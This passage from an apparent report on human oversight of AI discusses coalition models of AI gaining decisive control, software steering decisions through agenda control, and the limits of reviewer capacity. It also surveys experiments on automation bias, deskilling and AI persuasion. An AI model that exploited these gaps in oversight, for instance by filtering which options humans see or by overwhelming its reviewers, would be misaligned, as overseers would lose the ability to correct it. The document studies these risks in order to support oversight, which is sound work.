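Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This condition can also hold when people are in charge. A jury that must be unanimous has a single minimal coalition, made up of all its jurors, and a human dictator is a minimal coalition of one. Any person in the coalition can veto any choice, but if it contains only AI systems, people have no formal influence left.

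People would find it hard to leave such a state, because a coalition that controls every decision also controls whether to change who decides. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux says that AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he also points to lost skills and the cost of removing AI. These two obstacles don't follow from the structure of the coalitions, so each needs separate evidence.

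MIT describes another model of how people might lose skills. In this model, people add to a shared stock of knowledge by learning, and they must keep learning to sustain it. AI agents that supply good answers weaken the incentive to learn, and the stock of knowledge has a tipping point. Modestly accurate AI can bring a net benefit, while very accurate AI leaves people worse off overall. The loss of knowledge is worst when the AI is very good, whereas an organisation can give a vote to a system of any quality.

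The coalition model misses one way the benefits official can lose influence. It treats her removal as disenfranchisement and the software's choice of which claims she sees as agenda control. But if she keeps her job and can no longer judge the drafts, she remains a full member of her coalition and the count doesn't change. Boudreaux suggests watching other trends, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI's authority covers. Those would help, although a falling override rate is ambiguous, since people would also override the software less often if it had improved.

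Moon and Boudreaux offer a framework for measurement, and they derive their results mathematically, not from counts of coalitions in real institutions. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would apply the framework. The metrics do not assess whether a group decides well. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) take up that question for an electricity grid in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*.

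### Picking the winner without a vote

Agenda control is easiest to see in a puzzle that dates from the eighteenth century. Suppose a hospital board must choose site A, B or C for a new clinic. The doctor on the board ranks the sites A, B, C from best to worst. The accountant ranks them B, C, A, and the mayor ranks them C, A, B.

If the board votes on two sites at a time, A beats B because the doctor and the mayor prefer it. B beats C with the votes of the doctor and the accountant, but C beats A with the votes of the accountant and the mayor. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no site beats both of the others.

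Now suppose that scheduling software sets up a vote between two sites, then a vote between the winner and the third. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. The last site to enter always wins, so the software can make any site win by choosing the order, even though it has no vote.

Board members who foresee this can vote tactically, but that only changes which order produces which result. The software can still get any of the three sites chosen by setting the order. If B meets C first, for example, the members can work out that B would lose to A in the second round and that C would beat A, so their first vote is in effect a choice between A and C. The accountant and the mayor prefer C, so C wins.

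Any two board members can still carry a vote throughout, and every minimal winning coalition consists only of humans, so an audit of the votes alone would find nothing wrong.

Such circles need not be common. If three voters each rank three options at random, a circle appears in only one case in 18. In the other 17, one option beats both others and wins whatever the order of the votes. The software could still change the result by leaving that option off the list. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

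To exploit a circle in the board's preferences on purpose, a system would have to know what each member wants and have some goal of its own. It can leave out a good option without either. If the software rejects every site above a certain land price, and the best site is just above it, the board loses its preferred choice to a crude filter. The software hasn't gained power in any interesting sense, but the board has still made an uninformed decision.

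In the puzzle, the members have fixed preferences and accept the list they receive. A real mayor who remembers the missing site can ask why it isn't there. That safeguard works reasonably well for three clinics but poorly for 10,000 benefit claims, because no official could know what the software had left out.

### When advice from AI makes people less accurate

People can also receive the right options and good advice but combine the advice badly with what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models one such mistake, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's information as independent of her own although both rest partly on the same evidence.

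One medical example involves a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy patients. Because far more patients are healthy than sick, a single alarm means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If the doctor and the AI draw on different evidence, two alarms together raise the chance to 83.1 per cent. If the AI only repeats what the doctor saw on the same X-ray, the two always agree and the second alarm adds no information. The chance of disease is still 6.5 per cent, but a doctor who takes the agreement for confirmation will believe it is 83.1 per cent.

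The full model concerns estimates of an unknown quantity, which could be a benefit claimant's true income. The official and the software each have a set of clues, and each forms an estimate from them. Precision, the inverse of the variance, measures how closely such estimates cluster around the truth. The model has four quantities:

- τ_0 is the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the file.
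- τ_H is the precision of the human's clues.
- τ_A is the precision of the AI's clues, which serves as the measure of its capability.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the human already has.

An official who combined the two estimates optimally would discount the shared clues. One who neglects the correlation counts them twice. With T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A, the average squared errors are:

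- Human alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_A)
- Human with AI, neglecting the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

Without overlap, the last term would be zero and the official's method would be correct. The table gives the errors when τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and the official already has 60 per cent of the software's clues.

| AI precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, neglecting overlap | Human with AI, combining optimally |
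|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

In the first row, the software is so weak that consulting it makes the official slightly worse. Amin and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the overlap exceeds one half and τ_A is below (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 here. In the second row, the software and the official are equally precise and do better together than either alone. In the third row, the software alone has a smaller error than the official who uses it.

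In this model, an official who optimally combines her own clues with the software's output never does worse than the software, and she does better if she has any clue that it lacks. Her advantage in the third row is small, at 0.397 against 0.400, because the software already has nine-tenths of her clues. If she double-counts those shared clues, the harm outweighs the benefit of the remaining tenth, and she does worse than the software.

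Their Proposition 5 states when this happens. The AI alone beats the assisted human if and only if τ_A exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to this condition:

2λτ_A(τ_0 + τ_A) > τ_H(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A)

The left side grows faster than the right as τ_A increases, so for any given overlap, a sufficiently precise AI passes the threshold. In the example, the threshold is about 1.21, so the software has to be about 21 per cent more precise than the official's own clues. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving while people keep using it in the same way. The threshold would rise if people learned to recognise the overlap, or if interfaces separated new information from old.

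Proposition 5 also shows how capable the AI has to be. It gives a critical level of overlap:

λ̄ = 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H))

With the figures in the example, λ̄ is 0.75. Below that level, the AI must be more precise than the human by some margin before it does best alone. Above it, the AI does best alone as soon as it is more precise than the human, and there is no level of capability at which the two together do better than either would alone. In both cases, the AI has to surpass the unaided person at the task in hand. That task can be narrow, so this requires far less than superiority at everything, but the model gives no reason to put a less precise system in sole charge.

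A manager could still be misled into removing the official. If the overlap rises to 85 per cent and the software is slightly less precise than the official, at 0.95, her error is 0.500 without the software and 0.525 with it, while the software's own error is 0.513. If the office already uses the software everywhere, the manager may compare only her error with the software and the software's own error. He would conclude that she makes the software worse and replace her with it, although she would be the most accurate of all if she worked without it.

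Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mostly on the field of work. If each new generation of AI draws more clues from the same records, the shared proportion stays roughly constant while precision rises. That proportion can change when AI gains access to new kinds of data, or when people turn their attention to things the AI can't observe.

The model's assumptions are fairly strict. The person knows exactly how precise she and the AI are, and her only mistake is to ignore the overlap. She makes one decision and doesn't learn from earlier ones. The model leaves out automation bias and fatigue. It measures only error, so an arrangement can rank best even if it leaves nobody who understands how the decision was made. A minister could use the model to find which arrangement estimates incomes most accurately, but not whether anyone will still be able to correct it in two years.

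Amin and colleagues left measuring the overlap to future work. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) has since estimated a related model for yes-or-no decisions, with one parameter for a worker's awareness of the overlap and another for her trust in the AI. The data come from ChatBench, a collection of people's answers to test questions with and without a chatbot. By comparing the same workers' performance with different AI systems, Bennouna can separate the accuracy lost to correlation neglect from that lost to too little trust.

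AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the optimal weight. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two chatbots, fell in the region where the AI does better alone, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8b was on the boundary of the region where the person and the AI do best together. Bennouna estimates that better-calibrated trust would recover about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

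These results complicate the worry about overreliance, because the workers trusted the AI too little and did worse than it could alone. But trusting it more isn't always better. In Bennouna's model, distrust can partly compensate for double-counting, so a worker who corrects only one of the two mistakes may become less accurate. Both chatbots date from 2024, and answering test questions is very different from deciding whether a family keeps its income. Still, this is one case in which a researcher has estimated such a model's quantities from people's behavior.

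### How many cases a person can review

The official in Amin and colleagues' model has all the time she needs. A simpler piece of arithmetic applies when she doesn't. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, gives the condition for substantive review as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L is larger than C, reviewers either skip some outputs or give each one less attention, so they detect fewer errors.

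Suppose a company runs 50 AI agents, each of which takes 20 actions an hour, and sends 10 per cent of those actions to a person for review. That makes 100 reviews an hour. At two minutes each, they take 200 minutes, so the company needs 3.3 reviewers working without a break. If it employs only one, she has 36 seconds per case, half the time the benefits official has for a claim. If she spends two minutes on each, she finishes 30 cases an hour and leaves 70 unreviewed.

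Three reviewers would be too few, because they could handle only 90 of the 100 cases that arrive each hour. The backlog would grow by ten cases an hour, and after eight hours a new case would wait nearly an hour. Even four reviewers, who have spare capacity on average, can be too slow. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models review as a queue in which cases arrive at random and take varying times. For this company, its formula gives an average wait of about two minutes with four reviewers and 24 seconds with five.

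Whether a two-minute wait matters depends on how long the company has to undo an action. *SARC* calls this time the "reversibility window" and treats escalating a case to a person as ineffective if the expected wait exceeds it. A payment that becomes final after one minute would usually go through before any of the four reviewers had looked at it. A fifth reviewer would bring the average wait within the window. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. If one fault set off alarms in many agents at once, when review would matter most, the waits would be longer.

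Even with enough time, reviewers can find only the errors in the cases they review. If 1 per cent of the agents' actions are wrong, they make ten errors an hour. If the company chooses cases for review at random, a person sees one of those errors on average, and the other nine take effect even if the reviewer is perfect.

A company would do better to send reviewers the riskiest tenth of the actions. If its filter caught eight of the ten errors, reviewers would see those eight with no extra staff. But the filter would then determine which cases reach a human, which is agenda control again. If the filter is an AI system with the same blind spots as the agents, the errors it misses will tend to be ones the agents can't recognise either. As in the benefits office, reviewers could partly check for this by examining a random sample of the remaining actions.

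*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that refers 500 actions a day to a human reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, because each referral uses up attention and pushes the reviewer towards approving by habit. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer spots every error in the actions she receives when she is sent almost none of them, and no errors when she is sent them all, with the share she spots falling in a straight line between the two. If the company picks actions at random, sending her half of them catches 25 per cent of all errors. Sending 90 per cent catches 9 per cent, the same as sending 10 per cent.

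The real peak depends on how quickly people tire, and few reviewers would lose attention in such a regular way. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports the same rise and fall in a test with language-model agents, though the results varied with the model used. These results support the general shape of the curve, but a company can't use them to work out how many cases its own staff can handle.

In these calculations, the load on reviewers depends on the number of agents, their speed and the share of actions that need a check, not on how clever the agents are. Doubling the number of agents doubles the load if they work separately. The load can grow faster if they also exchange messages that someone ought to check, because 50 agents form 1,225 possible pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster and on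 a larger scale than their overseers can follow, and warns that this can begin long before a failure reveals it.

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *READY*, a study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work, while the other needed review of 29.6 per cent.

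Better agents can even leave a company with more undetected errors. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate to 0.5 per cent, and the company responds by giving the agents four times as much work without hiring anyone. They now take 4,000 actions an hour and make 20 errors. The single reviewer still checks 100 cases an hour, at 36 seconds each, which is now 2.5 per cent of the total. If the company picks those cases at random, she sees one error every two hours on average, and 19.5 errors an hour go undetected, compared with nine before the upgrade.

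## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Formal models assume a rule for how people combine an AI system's advice with their own knowledge. Experiments can show how people actually use the advice. In a common design, a person sees an AI system's output and then makes each decision herself, much as the benefits official reads a draft and clicks "approve" or "return". She keeps her authority, so the AI can undermine her decision only by affecting her information, her understanding or her time.

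### How researchers measure automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias can keep a person from checking a system, yet she may come to no harm for years if the system is always right. Overreliance is narrower, because it requires a mistake that she could have recognised. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) defines overreliance more broadly, counting any human decision that follows a mistaken AI decision. The narrower definition excludes mistakes that nobody in her position could have caught, such as the merged tax records that reach the official's screen as a single total.

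Both are hard to see in ordinary work, because a draft that the official checked carefully looks the same afterwards as one she approved without checking. Researchers therefore use questions whose answers they know, and they often arrange for some of the AI's advice to be wrong. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment resembling office work, in which 2,784 participants looked at tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and either accepted values that an AI had extracted or flagged them as incorrect.

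The share of people who follow wrong advice can overstate the advice's effect, since some of them would have made the same mistake without it. Suppose 70 people out of 100 give the wrong answer that an AI suggested, but 50 out of another 100 who had no AI give it too. The advice then accounts for about 20 of the 70 mistakes. Researchers need an unaided comparison group to measure this. If they also score the AI by itself, they can tell whether involving a person improves on the AI's work.

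### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers for experiments that scored the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

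On average, people with AI did considerably better than people working unaided (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation interested only in measured performance would therefore have done better, on average, to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The result depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI helped people with two different tasks and was equally accurate at both.

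| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the pooled results, too, people working with AI did better than either alone when people were stronger at the task than the AI (g = 0.46). They did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), though still better than people alone (g = 0.74). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust advice about it.

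On balance, participants in the hotel review experiment relied on the AI too little, as did the workers in Bennouna's ChatBench estimates. Anyone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 73 per cent on the hotel reviews, but participants scored 69. They must therefore have rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its mistakes, by four reviews in every hundred. This is evidence against blind obedience to AI, which people sometimes infer from the overall loss. The double-counting in Amin and colleagues' model is another possible reason why people combine advice badly.

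How well the AI does a task relative to the person therefore matters a great deal, at least for accuracy. While the benefits software is worse than the official at assessing claims, the office probably gets the best decisions if the software advises her and she decides. Once the software becomes better than she is at that one task, her involvement may start to make decisions less accurate, and a manager has a defensible reason to remove her.

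Results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but on its own it was not distinguishable from zero. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance.

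Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. The experiments also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Current systems outperform people at more tasks, so if the same pattern holds, more tasks will now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

### When the advice is wrong

An average can also hide a few very bad decisions among many slightly better ones. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, looked for this pattern in a simulation of remote patient monitoring. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on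 the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These figures measure how well participants separated emergencies from other patients. If a nurse normally rates her concern three points higher for emergencies than for other patients, a loss of 100 per cent would mean she rates both the same, and a loss of 120 per cent would mean she is more concerned about the patients who are safe.

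Adding the annotations, which participants might have used to catch a bad prediction, changed little. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that it "swept everything else away". Participants followed the algorithm even when it was wrong on some cases they handled easily without it. This limits the hopeful reading of the bird images, because people can be better than an AI at a task and still fail to notice when they should overrule it.

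Morey and colleagues attribute this to the predictions changing how participants thought about the patients, not to laziness or a conscious decision to let the AI choose. Nearly all the participants were students, most of them undergraduates, so experienced staff on a real ward might recover better. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience helps.

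Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar effect in general reasoning. They call it "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool for a limited task, such as multiplication, and keeps control of the reasoning.

The 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with equal confidence.

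In the first of three studies, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence because people without it also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so comparing accuracy gives a fairer measure. The second study added a 30-second limit per question for some participants. The table shows that study's results for those who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

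| Participants with AI access | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, all | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 2, frequent users, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, frequent users, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |

In Study 1, the unaided scores come from a separate group. In Study 2, they come from one question that every participant answered without the chatbot.

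The first row implies that access to the chatbot raises people's average score if the chatbot is right on more than 36 per cent of questions, assuming they would use it in the same way however reliable it was. As with the birds, a weaker partner can improve a stronger one. A chatbot that was right 40 per cent of the time would be less accurate than the unaided participants, but people with access to it would answer 47.3 per cent of questions correctly, because they don't always consult it and they reject some of its mistakes.

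Among frequent users, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 44 per cent without a time limit and 35 per cent with one. These figures are rough because these people chose to use the chatbot often. But they fit the argument that people accept worse systems when they need to decide quickly, which may be reasonable for someone who has 30 seconds rather than ten minutes.

But better average scores don't make the decisions better informed. In Study 1, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. AI Frontiers mentions a comparable misjudgement in an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Software developers with early-2025 AI tools took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks,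 but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice made people less willing to give that answer, even when they stood to gain from being accurate. This matters because people who realize they don't know something can at least ask for more evidence. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect could differ with an AI that is usually right.

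Shaw and Nave's third study suggests that money and immediate feedback together can help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, were entered in a $20 lottery, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious of everything it said. Because they received both the money and the feedback, the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

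Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. The benefits official probably wouldn't get such feedback. If she wrongly refuses a claim, the family may appeal months later or never, and the appeal may go to someone else.

Participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted wrong advice better in Study 1, but test scores did not predict who followed the chatbot in Study 2, so an employer could not rely on hiring clever people to solve the problem.

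Relying on AI help can also make people worse at catching its later mistakes. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers, or both. In a Tech Policy Press summary of his research, *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, he writes that people relied more over time on formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers. When the system later made mistakes, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious ones. A manager who measured only the period before the mistakes would see faster work and conclude that the tool was a success. MIT Media Lab raises the same concern after a study of misinformation detection, and suggests that tools that guide people through questions and explanations may protect their judgement but be somewhat slower.

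### When the AI argues its case

An AI system can argue for an answer as well as present it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better than skilled human persuaders at changing people's minds. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

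The human persuaders in the first experiment included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could earn bonuses for being persuasive. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

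The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

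In these conversations, a system could outdo experts at influencing other people's choices because it was better in one narrow respect, the number of checkable claims it could make. It didn't need to reason better than a champion debater or surpass people at most things. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could write freely and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. For both human and AI persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their minds.

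Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). People kept the authority to decide and had plenty of information, but they could not tell which of it to believe. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could also leave citizens better informed, because some of the models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did. Whether it does depends on the model and on the people who instruct it.

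In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control conversation, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded, though. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. One conversation might therefore greatly influence someone who votes or signs a contract the same day but have very little influence on someone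 who decides next year. These experiments didn't test what happens when people talk to the same system every week.

The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would struggle to hold uninterested voters' attention for the 14 minutes that a typical political conversation lasted. The researchers told the AI which position to defend, so it was not pursuing an agenda of its own. Much of the power would go to whoever gives those instructions, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

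### When people have to work without the AI

Accurate advice can still weaken people's control if they lose the ability to manage without it, which is called deskilling. Beginners who use AI from the start may never acquire the ability, and the result for an employer is much the same, since nobody is left to take over. Researchers have to follow experienced workers for months or years to observe deskilling, but they can give beginners a new task and test them an hour later.

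A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* examined doctors who perform colonoscopies. Shaw and Nave cite it as evidence that repeatedly deferring to an AI's recommendations can erode doctors' unaided diagnostic performance. The evidence is important because these doctors already knew how to do the job. But it is hard to attribute any such decline to AI without comparing them with a similar group that keeps working without it, since patients, workloads and staff can change over the same period.

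Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who regularly used the language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code. Half had access to an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 per cent of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin put it at 17 per cent. The gap was largest in debugging, the skill of finding and diagnosing errors, which programmers need to check code written by AI. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by fixing them.

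The AI group didn't gain much in return. It was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But everyone in the group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. How much people learned with AI varied greatly with how they used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
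|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

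People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored far higher. So using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. But the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the AI, so those who scored higher may have had more interest or ability to begin with.

It may also be hard to persuade people to work without AI so that they keep their skills. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25 per cent still did so after explicit warnings.

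Bastani and colleagues conclude in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025) that AI can harm pupils' learning when it lacks guardrails. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports shorter study times for mathematics and less retained knowledge across a large population of students, with differences by age and supervision. According to the paper, calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made people more efficient without a comparable loss because students still had to do the reasoning themselves. Comparing AI with calculators therefore makes sense when a student has AI do the arithmetic, but not when the student has it solve the problem.

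Other experiments have found that AI's benefits disappear when people stop using it, but have not found that people end up worse off. In one that Shen and Tamkin describe, people wrote better social media posts and emails with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. In another, AI gave consultants without a technical background new data science abilities, which they lost when they no longer had access. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Such people are no less skilled than before, but an organisation that gives them work they can do only with AI becomes dependent on it.

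### What short tasks with low stakes cannot show

Participants in these experiments mostly risked a few pence, a small bonus or a poor quiz score. People may check advice more carefully when a patient could die, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* suggests that the stakes help to determine whether advice informs a person's judgement or replaces it. Professionals also have colleagues, training and legal duties that volunteers lack, but they face quotas, interruptions and managers who want them to work quickly. An experiment that leaves out these conditions could overstate or understate how much AI advice undermines professionals' decisions.

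Experimenters also have to include many mistakes to observe how people respond. About half of the chatbot's answers in Shaw and Nave's first study were wrong. If an official handled 400 claims a day with software that was wrong on one claim in a thousand, she would encounter a mistake about every two and a half days. Trusting the software would be much more reasonable than trusting the chatbot, but she would also get less practice at noticing mistakes. We can't tell which of these matters more from experiments where the advice is often wrong.

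Changes in skill are even harder to study in an hour. Shen and Tamkin measured what people learned about one software library. They did not test whether a profession loses its ability to find errors over ten years.

Most of these tasks also had known correct answers. Researchers could say that a nurse had misjudged a patient because they knew what had happened to him. Feedback may have made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective, but it is least available for the decisions that could do the most damage. A minister who relies on AI to decide whether to reform a pension system, or a general who relies on it to interpret a rival's troop movements, may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

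## Experiments on people who supervise systems that act

People who supervise a system have to notice problems while it is already acting, whereas people who receive advice can usually weigh it before anything happens. Experiments on supervision therefore give more direct evidence about autonomous systems. Many of them predate today's AI and concern industrial plants, cockpits and cars.

### What automation leaves for people to do

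The classic account of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is an argument about industrial control rooms, not an experiment. Bainbridge observed that designers who see human operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

Taking over is hard because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may control it as clumsily as a beginner. If he adjusts the heating and the temperature swings too far, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged the adjustment. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who takes over in an emergency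 has no time to prepare. He usually takes over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

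The operator may also be unable to judge what he sees. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check each decision in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since the employer may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that they should not build the plant.

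Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. On this account, supervision can get worse as a system becomes more reliable, even if the system is reliable only at its own narrow task.

### The same task at different degrees of automation

To find out whether autonomy itself causes these problems, researchers have to vary it while keeping the system's capability the same. Suppose one version of the benefits software shows the official a claimant's register data, while another uses the same data to settle the claim unless she objects. Both misread the same records. If officials cope worse when the second version fails, differences in capability or accuracy can't explain it.

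In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the system did more within one of the four stages of a task, or that it also took on later stages.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

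| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
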